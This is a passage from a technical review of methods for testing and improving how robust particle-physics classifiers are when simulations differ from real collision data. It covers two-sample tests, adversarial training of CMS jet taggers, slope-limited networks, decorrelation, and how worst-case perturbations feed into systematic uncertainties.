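where $X$ and $X'$ are random events from the first distribution, and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the second. It compares the average distance between events from different samples with the average distances within each sample. The test then reassigns the events to the two samples at random many times and counts how often this gives an energy distance at least as large as the original one. The energy distance is zero only if the distributions are identical, so with enough events the test will find any difference. But as Stone notes, it may need a large number of them.

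The choice of test can matter a great deal. *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data* (2026) compared many tests on a standard type of two-dimensional particle physics plot, in which one sample had an extra feature of the kind new physics might produce. The tests' chances of detecting it ranged from 29% to over 90%.

Another approach is to train a classifier and turn its output into a test. The New Physics Learning Machine, or NPLM, trains a function $f(x)$ to approximate the logarithm of the ratio between the density of the tested sample and that of a reference sample. It then calculates

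$$t=2\left[\sum_{\text{tested}}f(x)-\frac{N_{\text{tested}}}{N_{\text{reference}}}\sum_{\text{reference}}\big(e^{f(x)}-1\big)\right].$$

A large $t$ indicates a difference. The function is evaluated on the events it was trained on, so some apparent difference shows up even between identical distributions. Repeating the whole procedure on pairs of reference samples shows how large $t$ becomes by chance.

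In *Comparing Generative Models with the New Physics Learning Machine*, Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2025) compared the New Physics Learning Machine (NPLM) with five other tests. In one experiment, they rearranged the values within each feature, which preserves every histogram exactly but shrinks the correlations. A test that averages one-dimensional comparisons over all features was "totally insensitive" to this change. With 20,000 events and 20 features, NPLM detected weaker rearrangements than any other test could. A test that compares only means and covariances needed a rearrangement almost three times as strong as NPLM did, and the remaining three tests needed one at least 16 times as strong.

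This is encouraging for detecting changes in dependence, but a rearrangement can move values a long way, and Grossi and colleagues did not keep those moves within measurement uncertainties. NPLM also took 4.4 seconds per test, about 400 times as long as averaging one-dimensional comparisons. Its advantage shrank in problems with more features.

The number of events can decide whether a test finds anything. Cappelli, Grosso and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Validate Generative Models*, applied NPLM to FlowSim, a network that imitates a simulation of jets with 16 features. They compared samples of different sizes with a million reference jets from the original simulation:

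| FlowSim jets in the test | Median significance of the difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 |
| 20,000 | 1.6 |
| 50,000 | 3.8 |
| 100,000 | 7.1 |
| 200,000 | 11.8 |

FlowSim's errors were the same in every row, but it would have looked like a perfect imitation in a test with 5,000 jets, which is about the number of top-quark events in a balanced test sample from the top-quark study. The difference was clear with 200,000 jets.

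NPLM can also show where the difference lies, because $f(x)$ gives every event a score. In a separate example with four features, Cappelli and colleagues plotted the 1% of artificial events with the highest scores. For a poorly trained network, these events lay mainly in the tails of the distributions, where the network reproduced both the features and their correlations badly. A plot like this could help physicists trace a difference to a physical cause.

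The opposite problem arises with very large samples. In *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models*, Badaracco, Benevedes and colleagues (2026) fitted a normal distribution to normally distributed events. The fitted mean and width were slightly wrong because the training sample was finite, and a test rejected the fit once the test used more events than the training sample contained. They argue that the test should instead check whether the data agree with the model for some values of its parameters within their uncertainties. With this change, the fit passed with up to a million events, the most they tried.

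Physicists could include known errors in a simulation, such as the uncertainty in the jet energy scale, in the same way. A test would then not reject a simulation for errors that the analysis already allows for, but it would also be less sensitive to unknown errors that resemble known ones.

### The classifier's own output

A two-sample test can detect a difference that has no effect on the classifier, while missing one that does. Physicists can instead check the classifier's decisions directly. Suppose that a simulation predicts a signal efficiency of exactly 60%, but the true efficiency is 58%. With $n$ labelled signal events, the statistical error of the measured efficiency is $\sqrt{0.6\times0.4/n}$, and the difference reaches three standard errors at

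$$n=\frac{9\times0.6\times0.4}{0.02^2}=5{,}400.$$

If the prediction comes from a simulated sample of the same size, each sample needs about twice as many events, still far fewer than the roughly 30,000 that an ideal detector with an AUC of 0.507 would need. The score is an efficient test because it already combines the features in the way the perturbation exploits.

If physicists know which quantity to measure, measuring it directly can take less data than checking the classifier's output. In the example of two features with opposite correlations, a fall in the signal correlation from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces accuracy from 66.7% to 63.1%. It takes about 1,600 labelled events to see the loss of accuracy at three standard errors, but only about 500 signal events to see the change in the correlation.

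A larger difficulty is that real collisions have no labels. Suppose that 10% of the events in a sample are signal, and the classifier accepts 60% of the signal and 12.4% of the background, as in the top-quark task. It then accepts 17.16% of the whole sample, or 16.96% if the signal efficiency falls to 58%. Detecting this difference at three standard errors takes about 320,000 events. Even then, almost the same result would follow if the efficiency were still 60% and only 9.6% of the events were signal. Physicists are usually trying to measure the amount of signal, so they can't assume it in order to check the efficiency.

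Physicists also often blind the signal region, meaning they do not look at the data there until they have fixed every step of the analysis. This prevents them from adjusting the analysis towards a result they expect, but it also hides the scores that matter most. They can still see the control region, but Nachman and Shimmin showed in 2019 that the scores there can agree while a perturbation damages the classifier elsewhere.

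Bechtle and colleagues tested an extreme version of this with their Higgs networks. They split the events at a threshold on one reconstructed mass and restricted how much the histograms and correlations could change only on the background-rich side, the control region. The search could change events freely on the other side, where it altered almost every decision. Overall, it altered nearly 80% of decisions. In the control region, $D_{JS}$ was about 0.05 and $\Delta_F$ about 0.09. The result shows that agreement in a control region can't by itself limit an error that occurs only in the signal region. It doesn't measure these networks' robustness, because unlimited changes would mislead almost any classifier.

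Where the output is visible, its full distribution contains more information than the pass rate. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways to detect changes in two sets of small images, including added noise, rotations, missing classes and adversarial perturbations. One method compared the probabilities that an existing classifier gave to each class before and after the change. Another trained a new detector to distinguish the original images from the changed ones. Neither needed to know the images' true classes. Averaged over all the changes, they detected the following shares:

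| Changed images available | Using the existing classifier's output | Using a newly trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 67% |

For adversarial perturbations alone, the existing classifier's output revealed 43% of the changes with 100 images and 90% with 10,000. These perturbations didn't have to preserve histograms, so the percentages don't apply to the top-quark task. The existing output probably still has an advantage there when data are scarce, because a new detector has to learn what to look for from the same few events.

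This method can't separate a change in efficiency from a change in the amount of signal either, because it responds to both. It was designed to detect changes in class proportions.

A detected change may also be harmless. In one experiment, Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on objects photographed from one range of angles and tested it on the remaining angles. The tests correctly detected a difference, but the classifier was still accurate. To tell harmful changes from harmless ones, they obtained true labels for the images that the detector most confidently identified as new, then checked the classifier's answers. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images, but nobody can look up even that many for real collisions in the signal region.

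## Training against the shift and counting it as an uncertainty

Since checks on real data can miss a harmful shift, physicists can try to train a classifier to be less sensitive to such shifts. They can also add an uncertainty to their result for whatever sensitivity remains. However, the training can reduce the estimated uncertainty without reducing the actual error.

### Training on original and perturbed events

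Flek and colleagues retrained their three networks on either perturbed events alone or the original and perturbed events together. The table gives the signal efficiency at the same background rejection as before.

| Task | Training events | Efficiency on original events | Efficiency on perturbed events | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-quark or W pairs | Original | 0.600 | 0.580 | 0.020 ± 0.005 |
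| | Perturbed | 0.580 | 0.588 | −0.008 ± 0.007 |
| | Both | 0.603 | 0.614 | −0.010 ± 0.006 |
| Quark or gluon jets | Original | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.013 ± 0.003 |
| | Perturbed | 0.779 | 0.781 | −0.003 ± 0.004 |
| | Both | 0.806 | 0.802 | 0.004 ± 0.004 |
| Missing transverse momentum | Original | 0.490 | 0.480 | 0.011 ± 0.004 |
| | Perturbed | 0.479 | 0.464 | 0.014 ± 0.005 |
| | Both | 0.480 | 0.488 | −0.008 ± 0.004 |

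Training on both original and perturbed events removed the loss in all three tasks, but it reduced performance on original events by varying amounts. In the missing-momentum task, efficiency on original events fell from 0.490 to 0.480. The ordinary network also had an efficiency of 0.480 on perturbed events, so retraining lowered efficiency as much as the perturbation would have. That makes retraining a poor choice if real data contain no such perturbation.

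The quark–gluon network's performance on the original jets improved from 0.794 to 0.806. This task has the smallest sample, so the perturbed jets may have helped only because they added training examples. Adding randomly perturbed copies instead would test this, but Flek and colleagues report no such control.

The missing-momentum network trained only on perturbed events accepted 46.4% of the perturbed signal, while the network trained only on original events accepted 48.0% of it. This is hard to explain, because training on perturbed events should not make a network worse at classifying them. Efficiency may vary between training runs by more than the quoted errors of 0.3 points.

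The retrained networks also got an easier test than the original ones. Flek and colleagues built the perturbed events once for the full dataset, then split them into training, validation and test samples. They do not describe a new search against the retrained networks. These networks were therefore tested on the same kind of perturbation they had trained on, applied to different events. Retraining changes a network's slopes, so a new search might find other harmful perturbations.

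The top-quark results may show this problem. After training on both kinds of event, the network accepted 61.4% of the perturbed signal, while the ordinary network accepted 60.0% of the unperturbed signal. The perturbation seems to have made the events easier to classify, possibly because the search pushes signal and background in different directions. A network trained on many such events can learn to infer the class from the push, which image researchers call label leaking. The 1.4-point difference has an error of about 0.6 points, so it could be due to chance.

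### New perturbations at every training step

The adversarial training that Stein and colleagues applied to jets in 2022 avoids fixed perturbations. Before each update of the network, it computes new perturbations from the network's current slopes, and the update then uses only the perturbed jets. The aim is to find network parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon} L\big(s_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

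The inner maximum is the worst perturbation of one jet, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Finding the exact maximum for every jet would take too long, so Stein and colleagues approximated it with a single signed-gradient step. They scaled each of the 184 inputs to a standard deviation of 1 and used $\epsilon=0.01$ in training. The training sample contained about 8.3 million simulated jets.

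For the test, they used steps five times as large and computed them separately for each network. The ordinary and adversarially trained networks distinguished unperturbed charm jets from light jets almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.759 and 0.757. The perturbation lowered the ordinary network's performance by 21% and the adversarially trained network's by 8.2%. They looked for label leaking and found none.

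They attribute the improvement to a flatter loss. When they attacked the adversarially trained network with a large step, the impact parameters of light and bottom jets moved up about as often as down, and no direction was much worse for the network than any other.

But a loss that is flat close to an event can rise steeply further away, and a single step based on the local slope would not find that harmful region. Stein and colleagues left testing with stronger searches to later work.

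### Agreement with real collisions

A more important question is whether adversarial training helps with real errors in the simulation. Stein (2022), in *Adversarial training for b-tagging algorithms in CMS*, reported a test with DeepJet, the CMS jet classifier from the MiniFool study. The perturbations changed no input by more than 20% of its value. In simulation, the AUCs were:

| Jets to distinguish | Ordinary training, original → perturbed | Adversarial training, original → perturbed |
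|---|---|---|
| Bottom or light | 0.963 → 0.886 | 0.960 → 0.926 |
| Charm or bottom | 0.897 → 0.722 | 0.884 → 0.817 |
| Charm or light | 0.774 → 0.577 | 0.763 → 0.649 |

Adversarial training cost between 0.003 and 0.013 of AUC on the original jets and recovered about 0.04 to 0.10 on the perturbed ones. The comparison with real collisions used three samples from 2017, each enriched in one type of jet. Stein measured the disagreement between the score histograms in data and simulation by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the square of the distance $D_{JS}$. Adversarial training changed this divergence as follows:

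| Score | Light-jet sample | Charm-jet sample | Bottom-jet sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom against light | −82% | −28% | −5% |
| Charm against bottom | −84% | +31% | +19% |
| Charm against light | −51% | −22% | −39% |

The agreement improved in seven of nine cases, greatly for light jets and less for the others. Stein gives no statistical errors, so the smallest changes may mean little. The 31% increase in disagreement occurred because the adversarially trained network identified charm jets better in real data than in simulation, so it does not indicate a failure on real jets.

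A network that gave every jet the same score would show perfect agreement, so better agreement alone is not enough to recommend a network. DeepJet kept nearly all of its AUC, so its improvement for light jets probably doesn't come from losing useful information. Stein used the same $\epsilon$ for all jet types and suggests that a separate value for each might work better.

Stein (2023), in *A modern framework for jet tagger development*, repeated the comparison using a transformer and again found much better agreement. That result comes from a light-jet sample, where DeepJet had also improved most, and includes only statistical uncertainties.

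CMS now uses adversarial training routinely. Its main classifier for jets in recorded collisions is the Unified Particle Transformer, or UParT (Sarkar, 2026, *Machine learning in online and offline reconstruction and identification with CMS*). Unlike a signed-gradient step, UParT's adversarial training moves each input in proportion to the size of the loss gradient for that input, so it barely changes inputs that have little effect on the loss (Sarkar, 2024, *UParT*).

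CMS's *Flavour tagging performance of the updated Unified Particle Transformer algorithm* (2025) compares several generations of jet classifier in simulation. The percentages show how many bottom jets each one identifies when it lets through a given share of other jets:

| Classifier | 1% of other jets pass | 0.1% pass | 0.01% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJet | 82.8% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| RobustParT | 81.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% |
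| ParticleNet | 85.8% | 70.6% | 51.2% |
| UParT, second version | 85.9% | 73.4% | 59.6% |

RobustParT, an earlier transformer with adversarial training, was less efficient than DeepJet at the loosest of these thresholds and more efficient at the other two. UParT has the highest efficiency at all three, so a classifier trained adversarially can still perform very well in simulation. However, the classifiers differ in design and training data, so the table cannot show how much adversarial training alone reduces efficiency. It also contains no comparison with real collisions.

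CMS still has to calibrate its classifiers. Physicists measure a classifier's efficiency in real data, using samples rich in a known type of jet, and divide it by the efficiency in simulation. They use this ratio, called a scale factor, to correct the simulation. Sarkar (2024), in *Run 3 performance and advances in heavy-flavor jet tagging in CMS*, shows that these corrections considerably improve the agreement between data and simulation for ParticleNet, although its corrected performance is somewhat worse than in the uncorrected simulation. De Moor (2024), in *Deep Learning for Jet Algorithm*, describes the purpose of robust training as better performance after calibration.

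### Limiting the slope of the score

Adversarial training protects only against perturbations similar to those found by its search. Limiting the slope of the classifier's score guarantees a bound on the shift for a perturbation of a given size, without requiring a search.

LHCb, another experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, uses such a limit in its trigger, the system that decides which collisions to keep. Reliability is especially important there because physicists cannot recover discarded collisions. Schulte, Albrecht and colleagues presented results from LHCb's neural-network trigger for particles containing bottom quarks at a German Physical Society (DPG) meeting. Kitouni, Nolte and Williams had developed the method for this trigger in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021). Their training procedure rescales a layer's weights whenever the layer could magnify differences between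 its inputs by more than a fixed factor. The product of the layers' factors limits the slope of the whole network.

Suppose that the slope of the score in each feature never exceeds $\lambda$ in size. The change in the score along a straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$ is then

$$|s(x+\delta)-s(x)|=\left|\int_0^1\sum_i\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}(x+u\delta)\,\delta_i\,du\right|\le\lambda\sum_i|\delta_i|.$$

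If each feature can move by at most $k$ uncertainty scales, the score can change by at most $\lambda k\sum_i\sigma_i$. An event whose score is further than this from the threshold keeps its class under every allowed perturbation, including ones that no search would find.

For example, suppose a network takes three momenta as inputs, each divided by a typical spread of 40 GeV. An uncertainty of 1.6 GeV then becomes 0.04. With $\lambda=1$ and each input moving by up to one uncertainty scale, the score can change by at most 0.12. An event with a score 0.5 above the threshold will stay above it, but one only 0.05 above might fall below. The bound adds the sizes of all the moves, so it holds even when they are coordinated, but it does not prevent coordinated moves. The number of events that could cross the threshold depends on the density of scores near it.

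The limit also allows any decision boundary. If each event's score is its distance from the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, then moving an event cannot change its score by more than the distance moved. The slope therefore never exceeds 1, however complicated the boundary is.

In the earlier example of two features with opposite correlations, this score is the smaller of $|x_1|$ and $|x_2|$, with the sign of $x_1x_2$. It leads to the same decisions as the product, so a weaker correlation reduces accuracy by just as much as before.

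Limiting the network's slope can help because the network can then give an event a high score only if the event is far from the decision boundary. A training loss that rewards high scores therefore favours boundaries that are far from most events. This may reduce accuracy where the classes differ only in fine detail.

### Penalizing dependence on known variations

Physicists can also train a classifier to give similar scores under different versions of a simulation. The training then minimizes

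$$\text{classification loss}+\gamma\times\text{dependence of the score on the variation},$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is called decorrelation. One way to measure the dependence is to train a second network that tries to infer from the score which version an event came from. The classifier is trained to make that impossible.

Ghosh and Nachman (2021) showed in *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties* how decorrelation can mislead. They trained networks on seven features to distinguish jets from W bosons from ordinary jets. At a signal efficiency of 10%, the rejection factor of the network trained without decorrelation differed by about 40% between Pythia and Herwig jets. Decorrelation reduced the difference to about 20% but worsened performance.

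They then tested both networks on jets from Sherpa, a third simulation program. The difference between Pythia and Sherpa was almost the same with and without decorrelation. Physicists who had only Pythia and Herwig would have halved their estimated uncertainty, even though the network was no more reliable on Sherpa jets.

The same happened with an approximate calculation of single top-quark production. Such calculations contain an arbitrary energy scale, which physicists vary by a factor of two to estimate the effect of the terms they left out. Decorrelation cut the classifier's sensitivity to this variation by at least half and its background rejection by roughly half. But the difference between the approximate calculation and a more accurate one stayed the same or grew.

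Ghosh and Nachman therefore advise against decorrelating theory uncertainties until physicists know all their components. They do not object to decorrelation when each component of an uncertainty has a clear statistical meaning, as the error of a measured calibration constant does.

Their warning also applies to training on perturbed events. After the top-quark network had trained on both kinds of event, its loss under the perturbation was −0.010 ± 0.006. An analysis that used the same perturbation to estimate its uncertainty would find none. A fairer estimate would need a new search against the retrained network, or a simulation program not used in training.

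DeepTau, the CMS classifier for tau leptons, includes a training method that aligns the network's distributions in simulation and real data, according to Sarkar. The method therefore compares simulation with real data instead of with a second simulation. However, physicists can do this only where they know roughly what the data contain, so differences that occur only in the signal region may remain.

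### The envelope procedure

To estimate the sensitivity that remains, Flek and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. Train the classifier on the original simulation.
2. Set an uncertainty scale for each feature from the known detector resolution, before seeing how much damage the perturbations do.
3. Search for harmful perturbations within these limits.
4. Check that the histograms and Pearson correlations agree within statistical errors, and that a detector network cannot tell the original and perturbed events apart.
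5. Apply the original classifier to the perturbed events and record the change in its performance.

They call the change an envelope, meaning a range of outcomes under the assumed uncertainties. It is 2.0, 1.3 and 1.1 points of signal efficiency for their three tasks. They describe it as a conservative estimate of the dependence on the model but not "a guaranteed bias in nature", and they hope it will usually be smaller than an analysis's other uncertainties.

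Their introduction instead suggests using the difference between the ordinary and retrained networks on original events. Training on both original and perturbed events changes the efficiency by +0.3, +1.2 and −1.0 points. For the top-quark task, the change is about a seventh of the envelope. This difference measures the effect of retraining, which need not match the effect of a simulation error on the result. The change in performance on perturbed events is closer to what an analysis needs.

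Bechtle and colleagues interpret the result of their CONSERVAttack search as an upper bound on the error that the usual checks do not rule out. Nachman and Shimmin's imaginary demon serves the same purpose. But CONSERVAttack does not limit its perturbations to the measurement uncertainties, so its bound is usually too loose to use as an uncertainty.

### Why a worst case is not a standard deviation

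Physicists usually enter an uncertainty into their final fit as a standard deviation, which requires an assumption about how likely errors of different sizes are. A search for the worst case provides no such probabilities. For the top-quark network's loss of two points, the standard deviation depends strongly on the assumption:

| Assumption | Standard deviation of the efficiency | Relative to an efficiency of 60% | Total with other uncertainties of 3% |
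|---|---|---|---|
| Two points are one standard deviation | 2.0 points | 3.3% | 4.5% |
| All errors up to two points either way are equally likely | 1.2 points | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| Two points are three standard deviations | 0.7 points | 1.1% | 3.2% |

The data do not favour any of these choices. The search also finds only perturbations that make the network worse, whereas a real error could equally mean that the network works better on data than in simulation. To find the other end of the range, physicists would have to search for perturbations that improve the network's performance.

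Another objection, which Stein makes about adversarial training, is that it is "totally arbitrary and unlikely" that real mismodelling would follow the network's steepest gradient. Suppose all moves have the same size and influence on the score. If 55% of the moves in a real error are harmful and 45% are helpful, the error would do a tenth of the damage it would do if every move were harmful, and the two-point loss would shrink to 0.2 points.

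There are reasons to think real errors align with the slopes to some extent. A network relies on whatever separates the classes in its training simulation. If the simulation exaggerates a relation between features, the network will rely on it too heavily and perform worse on real data. Stein also tested jet classifiers with random noise, with all inputs shifted up or down together, and with perturbations built for another network. Adversarial training made the classifier more robust in every case, so the benefit extends beyond perturbations that follow the classifier's own slopes. The better agreement with real light jets also supports this. None of this evidence establishes how closely a particular simulation error aligns with a particular network's slopes.

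The search may miss the worst allowed perturbation, so the envelope is not a strict upper limit either. A stronger search can raise the envelope but cannot rule out a worse perturbation.

A slope limit can provide the missing upper bound. Suppose it kept every allowed change in the top-quark network's score below 0.12 standard deviations of the signal scores. If those scores follow the normal distribution assumed earlier, 4.7% of signal events lie within this distance above the threshold, so the signal efficiency at a fixed threshold could fall by at most 4.7 percentage points. If a search found a loss of 2.0 points, the worst case would lie between 2.0 and 4.7 points. This range would hold only for the assumed uncertainty scales.

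Counting the shift as an uncertainty could also count an error twice, because analyses already include uncertainties for the momenta that the search changes. Analyses usually shift all similar jets in the same direction, while the search chooses a direction for each feature of each event, but the two kinds of variation can still overlap. Physicists could estimate the overlap by applying the usual variations to the same classifier and comparing which decisions change.

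### From a change in efficiency to a measured result

In an analysis, physicists usually fix the threshold in advance and subtract the background that the simulation predicts, so an unnoticed shift can affect both signal and background. A change in efficiency at a fixed background rejection is therefore not the same as an error in the measurement.

Suppose a sample contains 1,000 signal and 9,000 background events. The simulation predicts a signal efficiency of 60% and a background pass rate of 12.4%, so physicists expect 600 signal and 1,116 background events to pass. A perturbation then lowers the signal scores and raises the background scores by 0.026 standard deviations each, the same shift that reduced signal efficiency by two percentage points at a fixed rejection in the earlier example. At a fixed threshold, the signal efficiency falls to about 59.0% and the background pass rate rises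 to about 12.9%.

About 590 signal events and 1,164 background events now pass. Physicists subtract the expected 1,116 background events, divide the remaining 638 by 0.60 and conclude that the sample contained about 1,063 signal events. Their result is 6% too high, even though the classifier has become less efficient. A 3.3% uncertainty for the lost efficiency alone would have been too small and would have suggested an error in the wrong direction.

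Flek and colleagues leave the effect on event counts and fitted parameters to future work. An analysis that uses their procedure should pass the perturbed events through every step, including the background estimate. If physicists measure the background in a control region instead of taking it from simulation, some of the error may cancel.

### When to treat the result as a systematic error

For many classifiers, the envelope is best used as a diagnostic. If physicists can measure the efficiency in data, as CMS does for jets, the scale factor and its measured error should replace the envelope. Stein and colleagues' perturbation lowered the efficiency for bottom jets from 73% to 60%, which would require a scale factor of 0.82. If a real error of this size affected the calibration jets in the same way, the calibration would reveal and correct it. The envelope could still help physicists choose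 between two classifiers or decide which types of jet to calibrate most carefully.

The envelope also remains a diagnostic if it is small compared with the other uncertainties. If those total 5%, an additional standard deviation of 1% would raise the total only to 5.1%. Physicists could then report the test without including the envelope in their error.

A large envelope is worth investigating further. Physicists can examine which features moved together in the perturbed events, and in which kinds of event, and ask whether a known process could cause that pattern. For example, the simulated response to a jet might depend incorrectly on the number of tracks in the jet. If physicists can measure the size of this error in data, they can vary it in the simulation by one standard deviation in each direction and carry both versions through the analysis. The result is an ordinary systematic uncertainty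 with a physical cause and a probability attached.

If physicists can neither find a cause nor measure the efficiency, they could switch to a less sensitive classifier. Judging by Nachman and Shimmin's early-stopped network, training for a shorter time may be enough, though it reduces accuracy. If physicists keep the sensitive classifier, they could publish the range from the search separately from the total error. Adding the range in quadrature would treat a worst case under assumed limits as a measured standard deviation.
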